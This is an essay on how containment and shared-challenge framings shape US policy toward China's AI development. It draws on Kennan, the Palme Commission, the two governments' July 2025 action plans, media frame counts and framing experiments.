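# Containment or Cooperation: How Framing Shapes Policy Toward a Rival AI Power

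## The two framings and the rivalry they describe

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government has to decide what the other's progress means for its own safety. Officials make much of that decision in how they describe the problem, before anyone compares policies. A framing is a description of a situation that selects what the problem is, who causes it and what governments should do about it. In the containment framing, the main danger is the rival's AI power, so policy should limit that power and keep a lead over the rival. In the shared-challenge framing, the main danger is the technology, or the race to build it, so the rivals need joint limits.

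Both vocabularies appear in the AI action plans that the American and Chinese governments published within days of each other in July 2025. The American plan opens with President Donald Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The Chinese plan calls for international cooperation and a governance system built through the United Nations. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* attributes China's softer language to a mix of conviction and diplomatic strategy, so the wording alone is weak evidence of what Beijing wants.

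### What each side of the argument holds

The case for containment starts from the advantages AI could give the leading state. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, can strengthen an economy and a military and speed up the research that produces the next models. A state far enough ahead might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. China already uses AI in the surveillance and detention of Uighurs in Xinjiang, and a government like that would be hard to dislodge once dominant. On this view, the worst outcome is falling behind, and success is a lead that lasts until the rival gives up the contest or comes to terms. Supporters of containment can also accept that AI is dangerous in itself and argue that a comfortable lead gives a country time to be careful that it would not have in a close race.

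On the shared-challenge view, the worst outcome is a disaster that neither government wanted, such as an AI system that its developers cannot control or a weapon that a small group builds with a model's help. It would matter little which country the model came from. Racing makes such a disaster more likely because each side fears that time spent on testing will give the other the lead. Winning the race gives no protection against it. Success means limits that both sides keep and can check. One candidate is pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The governments need not be friends, as long as each would rather have both hold back than have both rush.

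The sharpest disagreement is between supporters of containment, who think a lead gives them time to work on safety, and critics, who think the effort to hold the lead uses up that time. The critics point to the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make another less secure and prompt it to respond. For example, a government that loses access to foreign chips may conclude that it must build its own quickly. If this effect is strong, containment creates part of the threat it is meant to meet, though if the rival would have pushed ahead anyway, restraint only gives up some of the lead.

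### Kennan and the widening of containment

The containment framing takes its name and much of its logic from George Kennan, then the second-ranking diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow. Kennan (1946), in *George Kennan's 'Long Telegram'*, traced Soviet hostility to a "traditional and instinctive Russian sense of insecurity" that Marxist doctrine had made more dangerous. He wrote that argument would not move the Soviet leaders, but that they were "highly sensitive to logic of force" and usually withdrew when they met strong resistance. He believed the West was stronger and could manage the problem without a general war. He also thought much depended on the health of American society, and he closed by warning that the greatest danger was becoming like the adversary.

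The National Interest's *Kennan's Containment Strategy* points out that the word "containment" does not appear in the telegram. It reached the public in July 1947 in a *Foreign Affairs* article signed "X", in which Kennan (1947) called for "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". He ruled out threats and bluster, and advised that American demands should leave Moscow a way to comply without losing too much prestige. He expected such a policy to add to the strains inside the Soviet system until they ended in "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power".

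Kennan later insisted that he had meant a political danger. The Soviet Union of 1946 was exhausted and had never tested a nuclear weapon. Kennan (1985), in *Containment Then and Now*, recalled an "ideological-political threat" that communist parties obedient to Moscow might take power in Italy, France or Japan. He had advised ending needless concessions, steadying those countries, and then discussing a general settlement. The historian Leffler (2006), in *Remembering George Kennan*, likewise stresses that Kennan wanted negotiating from strength to lead to real negotiation and compromise.

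The article was looser than that, referring to "unalterable counter-force at every point" where the Russians encroached. According to Leffler, Kennan came to regret the phrase because it suggested military force everywhere. The columnist Walter Lippmann attacked the idea within months, predicting that it would tie the United States to endless military holding actions around the Soviet periphery. In 1967 Kennan said he had meant "the political containment of a political threat", but American Foreign Relations' *Containment* reports that some scholars regard this explanation as disingenuous. They have a point, since Wright, in *Mr. "X" and Containment*, found military implications from the beginning in Kennan's papers from the 1940s, and a steady assumption of American military superiority. Force seems to have backed Kennan's policy without being its main instrument.

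Kennan's successors made military force the main instrument of containment. The Truman Doctrine of 1947 came close to promising to resist Soviet expansion everywhere, whereas Kennan had wanted to choose where to resist. Teaching American History's *The Long Telegram* dates the militarisation of containment to NSC 68, a 1950 government policy paper drafted by Kennan's successor, Paul Nitze. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2004), Kennan lost the argument because he judged Soviet intentions, while his colleagues, especially after the Soviet atomic test of 1949, looked at capabilities and would not risk being wrong. An official today who shifts from judging what China wants to judging what it could do can also end up with a much larger policy.

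The original analysis also had a gap. Kennan knew that the war had killed some 27 million Soviet people and that Stalin talked constantly of a German revival, but he treated Soviet fears as neurotic. Leffler thinks that was part of the telegram's appeal, since officials who accepted it saw no legitimate Soviet interests to accommodate and no reason to seek a compromise.

### The Palme Commission and common security

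The Cold War source of the shared-challenge framing is the nuclear arms race. In April 1982 the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, adopted the report *Common Security*. The commission wrote that "States can no longer seek security at each other's expense". *Policies for Common Security* (1985), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, states the basic idea that no country can make itself secure in the long run through its own military decisions alone, because its security also depends on how its adversaries act and react.

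*Common Security 2022* (2022), from the Olof Palme International Center, reprints the commission's six principles. They include that all nations have a legitimate right to security, that military superiority cannot provide it, and that governments should avoid "linkages" between arms negotiations and political events. Applied to AI, this last principle would mean continuing talks during a trade dispute. The Institute of Europe in Moscow sees it as a strength of common security that states with opposed interests elsewhere can still agree that they share one problem. The commission itself had both American and Soviet members.

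The report got a cool reception in Washington. Barry Blechman, an American expert who worked for the commission, recalled that arms control organisations received it well but that the media and the political establishment mostly did not. Common security also has an obvious weakness in that it needs a partner. The Olof Palme International Center itself called Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine a catastrophic breakdown in common security.

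Kennan and the commission both assumed that the rival was afraid, but they disagreed about the source of the fear. In 1946 Kennan thought it arose inside Russia, from the insecurity of its rulers, so American reassurance could do little to reduce it. The commission thought that a state's fear depended on what its adversary did, so the adversary could reduce it. By 1985 Kennan had moved much closer to the commission's view. He wrote that what most needed containing was "not so much the Soviet Union as the weapons race itself", because the race bred suspicion and could lead to disaster through error, computer failure or a misread signal. His view of Stalin had not softened, but he thought the situation had changed and that policy should change with it.

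### The rivalry in December 2026

The present contest is largely over compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. The United States restricts China's supply through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or other technology abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A developer short of compute can save some of it through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in this rivalry often without the owner's permission. The United States also depends on China, which processes about 90 percent of the rare earth minerals that the hardware requires.

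The United States leads China in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Those figures run only to about early 2026, and the gap has varied since. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that, as of 8 December, American companies held all ten top places in the ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points. It trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points, up from a gap of four in January.

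Some of that jump comes from a change in measurement. Artificial Analysis revised its index during the year to give more weight to unpublished questions and complex agentic tasks, and Chinese models do worse on both. But even on the revised index, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month. Other estimates differ widely. The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record, while *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a lag of up to nine months in late November. Six to nine months is a fair working estimate, and any quoted gap should be accompanied by the measure used.

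China has different strengths. Most of its laboratories release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run or alter them. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face, the largest such family there. China also has a much larger number of capable developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts dozens of Chinese companies with an American frontier contested largely by three, and adds that China concentrates on spreading practical uses through its economy. ByteDance's video generator is among the best of its kind. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Price used to be a strength too, but that advantage is slipping. By Huxiu's figures, Zhipu's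 GLM-5.4 costs about five times as much per task as OpenAI's higher-scoring GPT-6.2 Sol.

### One model, two readings

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared models on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so the results probably overstate the model's ability, but they put it close to the frontier. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that Chinese models were just a few months behind, and that the Trump administration had made fresh threats amid accusations of intellectual property theft. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese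 AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that American AI policy was at a crossroads.

Suppose two advisers brief the same American official that week, one from each framing.

| | Containment adviser | Shared-challenge adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is a few months | The lead is too thin to rely on, and the controls have leaks. | Controls buy months at best, so neither country can race its way to safety. |
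| The weights are public | China's military can use the model, and users worldwide will come to depend on Chinese technology. | Nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is out, and criminals threaten both countries. |
| American firms suspect copying | Distillation hands the rival what American companies paid for. | What one country builds soon exists in the other, so each depends on the other's safeguards. |
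| Recommendation | Tighten chip controls, block distillation and build faster at home. | Open talks on testing before release and on limits that both sides can check. |

The shared-challenge adviser could cite Epoch AI's finding that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by only four months on average. The containment adviser could cite the same figure as a reason to hurry. They disagree about premises that no one can test by looking at Kimi K3, such as what China would do as an equal and whether it would keep a bargain.

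By December the gap had widened again, but neither adviser has to change their advice. The first can credit the controls and ask for more of them. The second can argue that a country that is ahead has something to offer in talks and can slow down at the least risk. If an adviser recommends the same policy whether the rival gains or falls back, the recommendation must rest on something other than the size of the gap, and the official should ask what that is.

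Few governments hold either framing in pure form. Shortly before releasing its July 2025 plan, which used the language of dominance, Washington agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China again, in a deal that eased Chinese limits on rare earths. Fear of catastrophic risk then put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Beijing talks of cooperation while it pursues an open-model strategy that, in Luong's analysis, reinforces its industrial dominance. An official can, without contradiction, want both to keep the best chips out of Chinese hands and to agree on a joint limit on the most dangerous systems. But the official has to choose between these aims when, for instance, China asks for chips in exchange for a limit.

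## How to identify the framing in a policy document

Few policy documents state their framing, so readers have to infer it from the text. The usual starting point is Entman's *Framing* (1993), which defines framing as selecting parts of reality and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember. Entman lists four things a frame can do: define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example is American news about foreign affairs during the Cold War, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy.

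The four functions become a procedure if the reader takes them in order and adds a fifth step for omissions.

1. Find the problem. The title and opening usually give it away, as does any sentence about what will happen if the government does nothing. Write down who would suffer and from what.
2. Find the cause. It may be a rival government, a condition such as a race or too much regulation, or the technology itself.
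3. Find the moral judgement. Look for words of praise and blame, and check whether the rival has any interests that the writer accepts as legitimate.
4. Find the remedy. List what the document tells people to do, who has to do it and who bears the cost.
5. List what the document leaves out, running through the same four headings.

Entman counted omissions as part of a frame. He noted that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later, and hardly anyone mentioned negotiation. Looking for omissions deserves its own step because nothing on the page prompts a reader to do it. Since any document leaves out countless things, the list should include only omissions of what a reader would expect to find, given the document's subject or a comparable document.

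A remedy that restricts only the rival usually points to the containment framing, while one that binds both sides usually points to the shared-challenge framing. Many documents will mix the two, and Entman acknowledged that a text need not perform all four functions. Recording the answer at each step is better than forcing one label onto the whole document.

### The two plans of July 2025

The American plan is a programme for federal agencies, in three parts on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page summarises it, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, reproduces the detailed recommendations. The Chinese plan, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), is a 13-section appeal to other countries.

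| Step | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The United States could lose a "race to achieve global dominance". | The world could miss AI's benefits, divide them unequally or suffer "unprecedented risks". |
| Cause | Adversaries "free-riding on our innovation", and "red tape" and a weak power grid at home. | "Technology barriers", an "AI divide" and a lack of common rules. No country gets the blame. |
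| Moral judgement | AI should reflect "American values" and resist "authoritarian influence". | AI is an "international public good", and states should respect each other's sovereignty. |
| Remedy | Cut regulation, build data centres, sell American AI to allies and deny advanced chips to adversaries. | Share data, computing power and open-source code, agree on standards and use the UN as the "main channel". |
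| Left out | Talks with Beijing, limits that bind both countries, and any danger from racing itself. | The United States, military AI, China's own ambitions, and any limit on how fast capabilities grow. |

The American plan's foreign policy is one of containment, but most of the plan concerns the American economy, and it treats some dangers of the technology as serious. It says the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", funds research on controlling those systems, and calls for the government to test models for help with biological and chemical weapons. A writer with a shared-challenge framing could have started from the same facts. But in this plan, unpredictable models are a problem because the military cannot rely on them, and the risks in American models matter partly as "a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. Even on screening orders for synthetic DNA, where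 a single careless supplier anywhere could endanger everyone, the plan mentions cooperation only with "allies and partners".

The Chinese plan fits the shared-challenge framing less well than its tone suggests. Only one of its 13 sections is about governing AI safety. That section calls for risk testing, shared information and emergency response, which are cooperative measures, but it contains no joint limit. Most of the other sections are about spreading AI faster and more widely. The two plans are opposed in tone, but a reader who compares their remedies will notice that both governments want to build more AI quickly.

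The request to "reduce and remove technology barriers" would cover American export controls, though the plan never mentions them. The American standards body ANSI, in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), read the whole document as a sign of China's ambition to shape global governance.

The comparison is a little unfair to both governments, because one text sets out domestic orders and the other is written for foreigners. China's domestic plans use different language. According to *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), the State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to use "first-mover advantage" and build a world science and technology powerhouse. That plan is much closer to the American one, so it is a better text for comparing ambitions. China's outward message has stayed steady since. In July 2026 the country's main planning agency and other departments issued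 another plan for international cooperation. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes it as covering eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development.

### How researchers count framings

Close reading works for two documents, but researchers have to count to find out how common a framing is. The best-known attempts come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. One of them, *Mainframes* (2020), searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for a "competition" frame, which describes AI development as a race between two or more actors. The frame included talk of an arms race, a "Sputnik moment" or a battle for talent. *Mainframes* also recorded whether each writer used the frame to explain the world, to motivate a change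 or to criticise the frame itself.

The number of articles with the frame rose over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most writers used the frame to explain. In the United States, the people most often linked with using it to motivate came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a much larger collection of 7.9 million articles, published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. After studying a hand-labelled sample of 10,000 articles, they wrote search rules for four frames. For example, they counted an article as using the competition frame if a term such as "arms race" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

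| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 |

Competition was clearly the most common of the four frames, but it appeared in just 1.3 percent of AI articles in 2020. Only 3,207 of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI used any of the frames, and much of the rest was plain business news. The researchers thought this left policymakers some room to shape the debate. They also found that specialist foreign policy outlets had grown more varied while general ones converged on competition.

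These figures need careful handling. The collection did not include the Wall Street Journal or the Washington Post. Three press-release services supplied 509 of the 1,702 competition articles, or about 30 percent, so much of what looks like media framing is companies describing themselves. The frame also covers rivalry between firms, so an article about Google and Amazon could count alongside one about the United States and China. When the researchers checked 250 AI articles, they found six that used a frame the search rules had missed. At the same rate across the whole collection, the rules would have missed around 2,900 articles, nearly as many as they found. The ranking of the frames is probably more reliable than the totals.

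Newer studies have mostly moved from newspapers to official texts, and several use language models to read them. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post, used one model to research every member of Congress and another to score their statements. One score rated China's role in a member's views on AI from 0 (no role) to 100 (the only motive). Most members who spoke about AI mentioned China, but the models found no substantial statements from 151 members, and the writer calls the scores noisy. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a more traditional study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, identified a theme of "AI nationalism", which ties AI to American business and democracy and leaves little room for criticism.

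The choice of texts strongly affects which framing a reader finds. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) mapped which terms occur together in AI governance texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. In the American texts, the best-connected terms included "risk", "right" and "privacy", and none of the top five referred to a race. Reading only those texts would give a very different picture of American policy from reading the 2025 plan.

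Other researchers have studied relations with China in general, and they disagree about which country follows the other's lead. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) used a language model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025. It found that American language became lastingly adversarial in March 2018 and Chinese language in May 2019. Confrontational American statements predicted a later hardening in Beijing, but China's own nationalist or self-confident language did not. This fits the idea that framing a country as a rival helps to make it one. However, Washington also announced major tariffs in March 2018 and blacklisted the Chinese company Huawei in May 2019, so Beijing may have been reacting more to American actions than to American statements.

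Geyiktepe and Rodrik (2026) found in *The China Backlash* that US presidents had grown steadily more negative about China since the early 2000s, but that Congress, the press and think tanks had already been negative for decades. Presidents seem to have followed the national mood rather than set it. A White House plan may therefore reflect a framing that was already common elsewhere. *MDAF* (2026), which codes the China policies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, found that after 2017 American policy increasingly described economic issues with China in terms of threat and vulnerability.

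### The argument over "arms race"

Critics objected to race language well before a White House plan used it in its title. In 2018 Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which distinguishes three dangers. Race rhetoric makes careful debate harder and encourages hostility towards the supposed rival, even if nobody is racing. An actual race leads competitors to cut corners on safety and may bring them into conflict, whoever wins. Victory could also concentrate great power in the winner's hands.

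The distinction is useful because a policy can address one danger and not the others. A secure American lead, for instance, might end the race but would not reduce the danger of victory. The dangers can also make each other worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the harsher view that the race for dominance began as "a fiction" promoted almost entirely in the West.

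Heather Roff objected to the comparison with weapons in her 2019 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, *The Frame Problem: The AI "Arms Race" Isn't One*. CSET cites her to support the point that AI has a vast range of uses and that talk of an arms race obscures which of them deserve priority. A country can count a rival's missiles and match them, but it is much less clear what it would mean to match a rival's use of AI in hospitals, factories and submarines all at once.

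In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) connects the rhetoric of an AI race with anti-Chinese racial stereotypes and with the "clash of civilizations", the idea that the world's deepest conflicts are between cultures. Her title plays on "yellow peril", an old racist image of East Asians as a menace to the West. Her argument bears on the second and third steps of the procedure. If a document blames a decision by the Chinese government, readers can check the claim, but if it blames the nature of the Chinese people or their civilisation, no evidence about Chinese policy could count against the claim and no change in that policy could address the complaint.

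The usual reply is that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the race framing was "incomplete" but that "the competition itself is real". He is right about the competition, given the chip controls and the close contest between models. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) went further and predicted an AI arms race, though it expected many separate races rather than one contest between two powers. Even some critics of the framing accept that competition will continue. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in *Beyond the AI Race*, calls the narrative deeply misleading but adds that changing it does not require giving up competition.

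The critics and their opponents may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Besides rivalry, the word "race" implies that both sides want the same thing, that there is a finish line, and that whoever reaches it first keeps the prize. According to Asia Times, the American plan compares AI with the space race. But Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that the space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit or landing on the moon, while AI development has no agreed end. A government might still be right to want a lead, but it would have to show what the lead is for, and calling the contest a race lets it skip that step.

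Readers can also infer little about the proposed remedy from the word "race." Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) collected examples from Congress. Republicans used the race to argue for more coal power, faster permits and lighter regulation. Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, used it to attack the Trump administration for selling chips to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes companies using it to lobby as well. One test is to replace "race" with "competition" throughout a document and see whether each recommendation still follows. Tighter chip controls probably would, but a waiver of environmental rules for mineral refineries would need a separate argument.

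### Where the procedure goes wrong

The most common mistake is to trust cooperative language. Chinese official commentary, for example, regularly condemns the race metaphor. *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) reports that the People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman blames "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" for holding back global governance. In the same article, a Fudan University scholar says that governance should not lock in existing technological advantages.

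China, which is behind, would gain most if Washington stopped thinking of AI as a race, because the case for chip controls would weaken. Scott and Luong both see a strategic interest behind China's open-source models, which help to shape technical standards. But an argument that serves a state's interest can still be correct, so self-interest is a reason to read on to the remedy the document proposes.

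Chinese texts differ widely at that step. The Global Times article calls for restraint from the United States and nothing new from China. Xiao proposes exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises on AI accidents and a channel for reporting incidents, all of which would require something from both governments. Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, says that race language is "not politically neutral" but concedes "a real technological rivalry". Paraná describes American restrictions and Chinese advances as reinforcing each other, which is the security dilemma. An adviser in Washington could use Xiao's proposals and Paraná's analysis whatever the motives behind them.

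Someone who rejects race language or worries about safety may still support containment. The CSET researchers criticised the arms race narrative in 2020 and, in the same passage, called American leadership in strategic areas of AI an important objective. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, which sounds like the shared-challenge framing. But, as Chen reports, he wanted democracies to slow only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. His company had already urged Washington in May to slow China's AI, according to Fudan University. He describes a shared problem, but a large part of his remedy is containment. President Joe Biden's farewell address had the same mixture. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him warning of new threats from AI and insisting that "America — not China — must lead the world".

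A keyword search can also miss a framing. The American plan's strongest containment measures are in its sections on export controls, which never name China and refer instead to "adversaries" and "countries of concern". A search for "China" would find the passage about China's power grid but miss the export controls on chips.

Translation can also obscure a document's framing. The most central term in the Chinese texts studied in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* was 安全 (*anquan*), which means both "safety" and "security". The words most closely associated with it included "stability", "testing" and "filing" (registering with the authorities). A translation that uses "AI safety" throughout may suggest a shared worry about losing control of the technology when the Chinese writer was thinking at least as much about public order. Before treating the phrase as common ground, an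 adviser should check which dangers the passage lists and who must prevent them.

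## How much a framing changes what people decide

Since the early 1980s, researchers have measured how much framing changes people's decisions, with results ranging from no effect to a swing of 50 percentage points. The largest swings come from puzzles about imaginary situations. Effects are usually smaller in experiments on AI and China, a subject on which many people already have opinions.

### The classic experiments

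The best-known result comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of these, 72 percent took the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes, described by how many people would die. Only 22 percent took the certain option when it was presented as 400 deaths. People were more willing to gamble when they were thinking about losses than when they were thinking about gains.

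If the result carries over to foreign policy, an official who believes the country is losing its lead in AI will accept more risk than one who believes it has a lead to protect. But other researchers have found smaller effects. In the *Many Labs* replication project, Klein and colleagues (2014) gave the disease problem to more than 6,000 people and found an effect about half as large as the original. In Anton Kühberger's 1998 review of 136 papers on framing and risk, the average effect was about 0.3 standard deviations. For a choice between two options, that is roughly the difference between 44 percent and 56 percent.

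In a second experiment, the name of a game affected cooperation more than the players' reputations did. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Advisers in the students' halls had picked those they thought most and least likely to cooperate, but the two groups behaved much alike. About a third of the players cooperated in the first round when the experimenters called it the "Wall Street Game", and about two thirds did when they called it the "Community Game". Israeli trainee pilots, rated by their instructors, showed the same pattern. The American sample was only a few dozen students, so the exact rates are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

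Later work helps explain why the name mattered. *Social Framing Effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) also found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game", but the difference vanished when the second player could see the first player's move before choosing. The label seems to have changed what people expected from the other player, not how much they wanted to cooperate. For the United States and China, this suggests that race language does the most damage when each government is guessing what the other will do. If so, verification (checking that the other party is keeping an agreement) would weaken the effect of the framing as well as catch cheating.

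### The first tests on AI policy

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 2018 survey of about 2,000 Americans in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested three short news articles about an arms race with China. One article quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. A third gave the same warning and also quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then rated two statements, one for investing more in military AI even if it worsened the arms race, and one for cooperating with China even if the U.S. lost some advantages.

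The experiment tested how three articles affected agreement with two statements, and only one of the six possible effects was clear. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. That figure seems to describe the change in how strongly people agreed on average, not the share who changed sides. The Hawking article made a similar argument but had little effect, so the Musk result could be due to who made the argument or to chance. The design may also have hidden some effects. Everyone, including the comparison group, first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment had no group that hadn't seen the competition frame.

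People's answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Many Americans did not see military investment and cooperation as alternatives.

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI for an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the organisation that sent them. Compared with the plain description, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information raised it by 28 percent. Emails about technological competition did no better than emails about ethics. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this held in both parties, and that one of the competition stories was about growing rivalry between the United States and China.

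The percentages are relative increases in clicks and webinar sign-ups, not shares of legislators, and opening a fact sheet doesn't show how a legislator would vote. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that mentioning China is uniquely effective at getting politicians' attention. A story about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition also got their attention.

### When people hear that a rival is building or leading

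Several newer experiments test a central message of the containment framing, that other countries are already developing the technology. *AI on the Battlefield?* surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that they supported lethal autonomous weapons more after reading that rivals or allies were developing them. It concludes that security concerns can override opposition to a taboo weapon. But few Americans fear an ally's weapons, so some participants may have found the technology more acceptable just because others were developing it.

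In the same experiment, competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. This fits the near-zero correlation from 2018. A containment message can increase support for building AI without reducing support for limits on it, so a government that has persuaded the public to back a race could probably still win support for a treaty.

In Gallup polling, Americans' support for developing AI-enabled weapons rose from 39 to 53 percent, and opposition fell from 48 to 32 percent, when the question supposed that other nations had developed them first (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). American defence officials frame the race in the same way, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). In a 2024 poll by the conservative America's New Majority Project, support for developing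 AI as fast as possible also rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, after respondents had considered the threat of Chinese leadership.

Both shifts are about 14 points, and both probably overstate the effect of framing. Neither pollster compared randomly assigned groups, and following up with a reason to change one's mind encourages people to change it. Mentioning a rival's weapon also gives people new information along with a new description. Someone can consistently oppose starting an arms race but not want to lose one, and so reasonably answer the two Gallup questions differently.

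Naming a frightening enemy does not always change people's views, either. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of opponent did not significantly affect support for autonomous weapons, but information about targeting risks did, in similar ways across the four countries.

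People's belief that they are behind may affect their decisions more than their actual position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely or take an unsafe step that was faster and paid more immediately but raised the chance of a setback. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They were more likely to choose an unsafe step after their opponent had done so, with the odds rising by roughly 80 to 90 percent in the fullest models. Players who were behind also took more risks, though that result was significant in only one of the two main models.

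These findings were exploratory, since the researchers looked for them after their planned tests had failed. The game also had real leaders and laggards, so it tested the effect of being behind rather than of being told so. But many Americans already believe their country is behind. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 percent thought the United States was. American models were actually several months ahead. Many people will therefore be ready to believe an official who says the country is falling behind, and a briefing that gives the measured gap could help.

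### The word "China"

The largest recent difference came from changing the partner's country, without any argument about China. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked 1,249 current and former US officials, think-tank staff and international relations scholars to judge a proposal for an unclassified project that had passed peer review. Only the partner's country and the scientific field varied. With German partners, 68 percent would fund the project without extra conditions, compared with 28 percent with Chinese partners. Among 7,154 US-based scientists, the figures were 48 and 30 percent.

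That 40-point gap shows how much the partner's country matters to people in the policy world, but it is not a framing effect like the one in the disease problem. Changing the partner from German to Chinese changes the facts, and some of the worry about military links may be justified. The projects were also about batteries, biotechnology, robotics and environmental science, not AI policy. An adviser should be more interested that safeguards could close most of the gap. Another 60 percent of the policy group would fund the Chinese project with safeguards, and only 13 percent would refuse it outright. Counting conditional support, the gap falls to about ten points.

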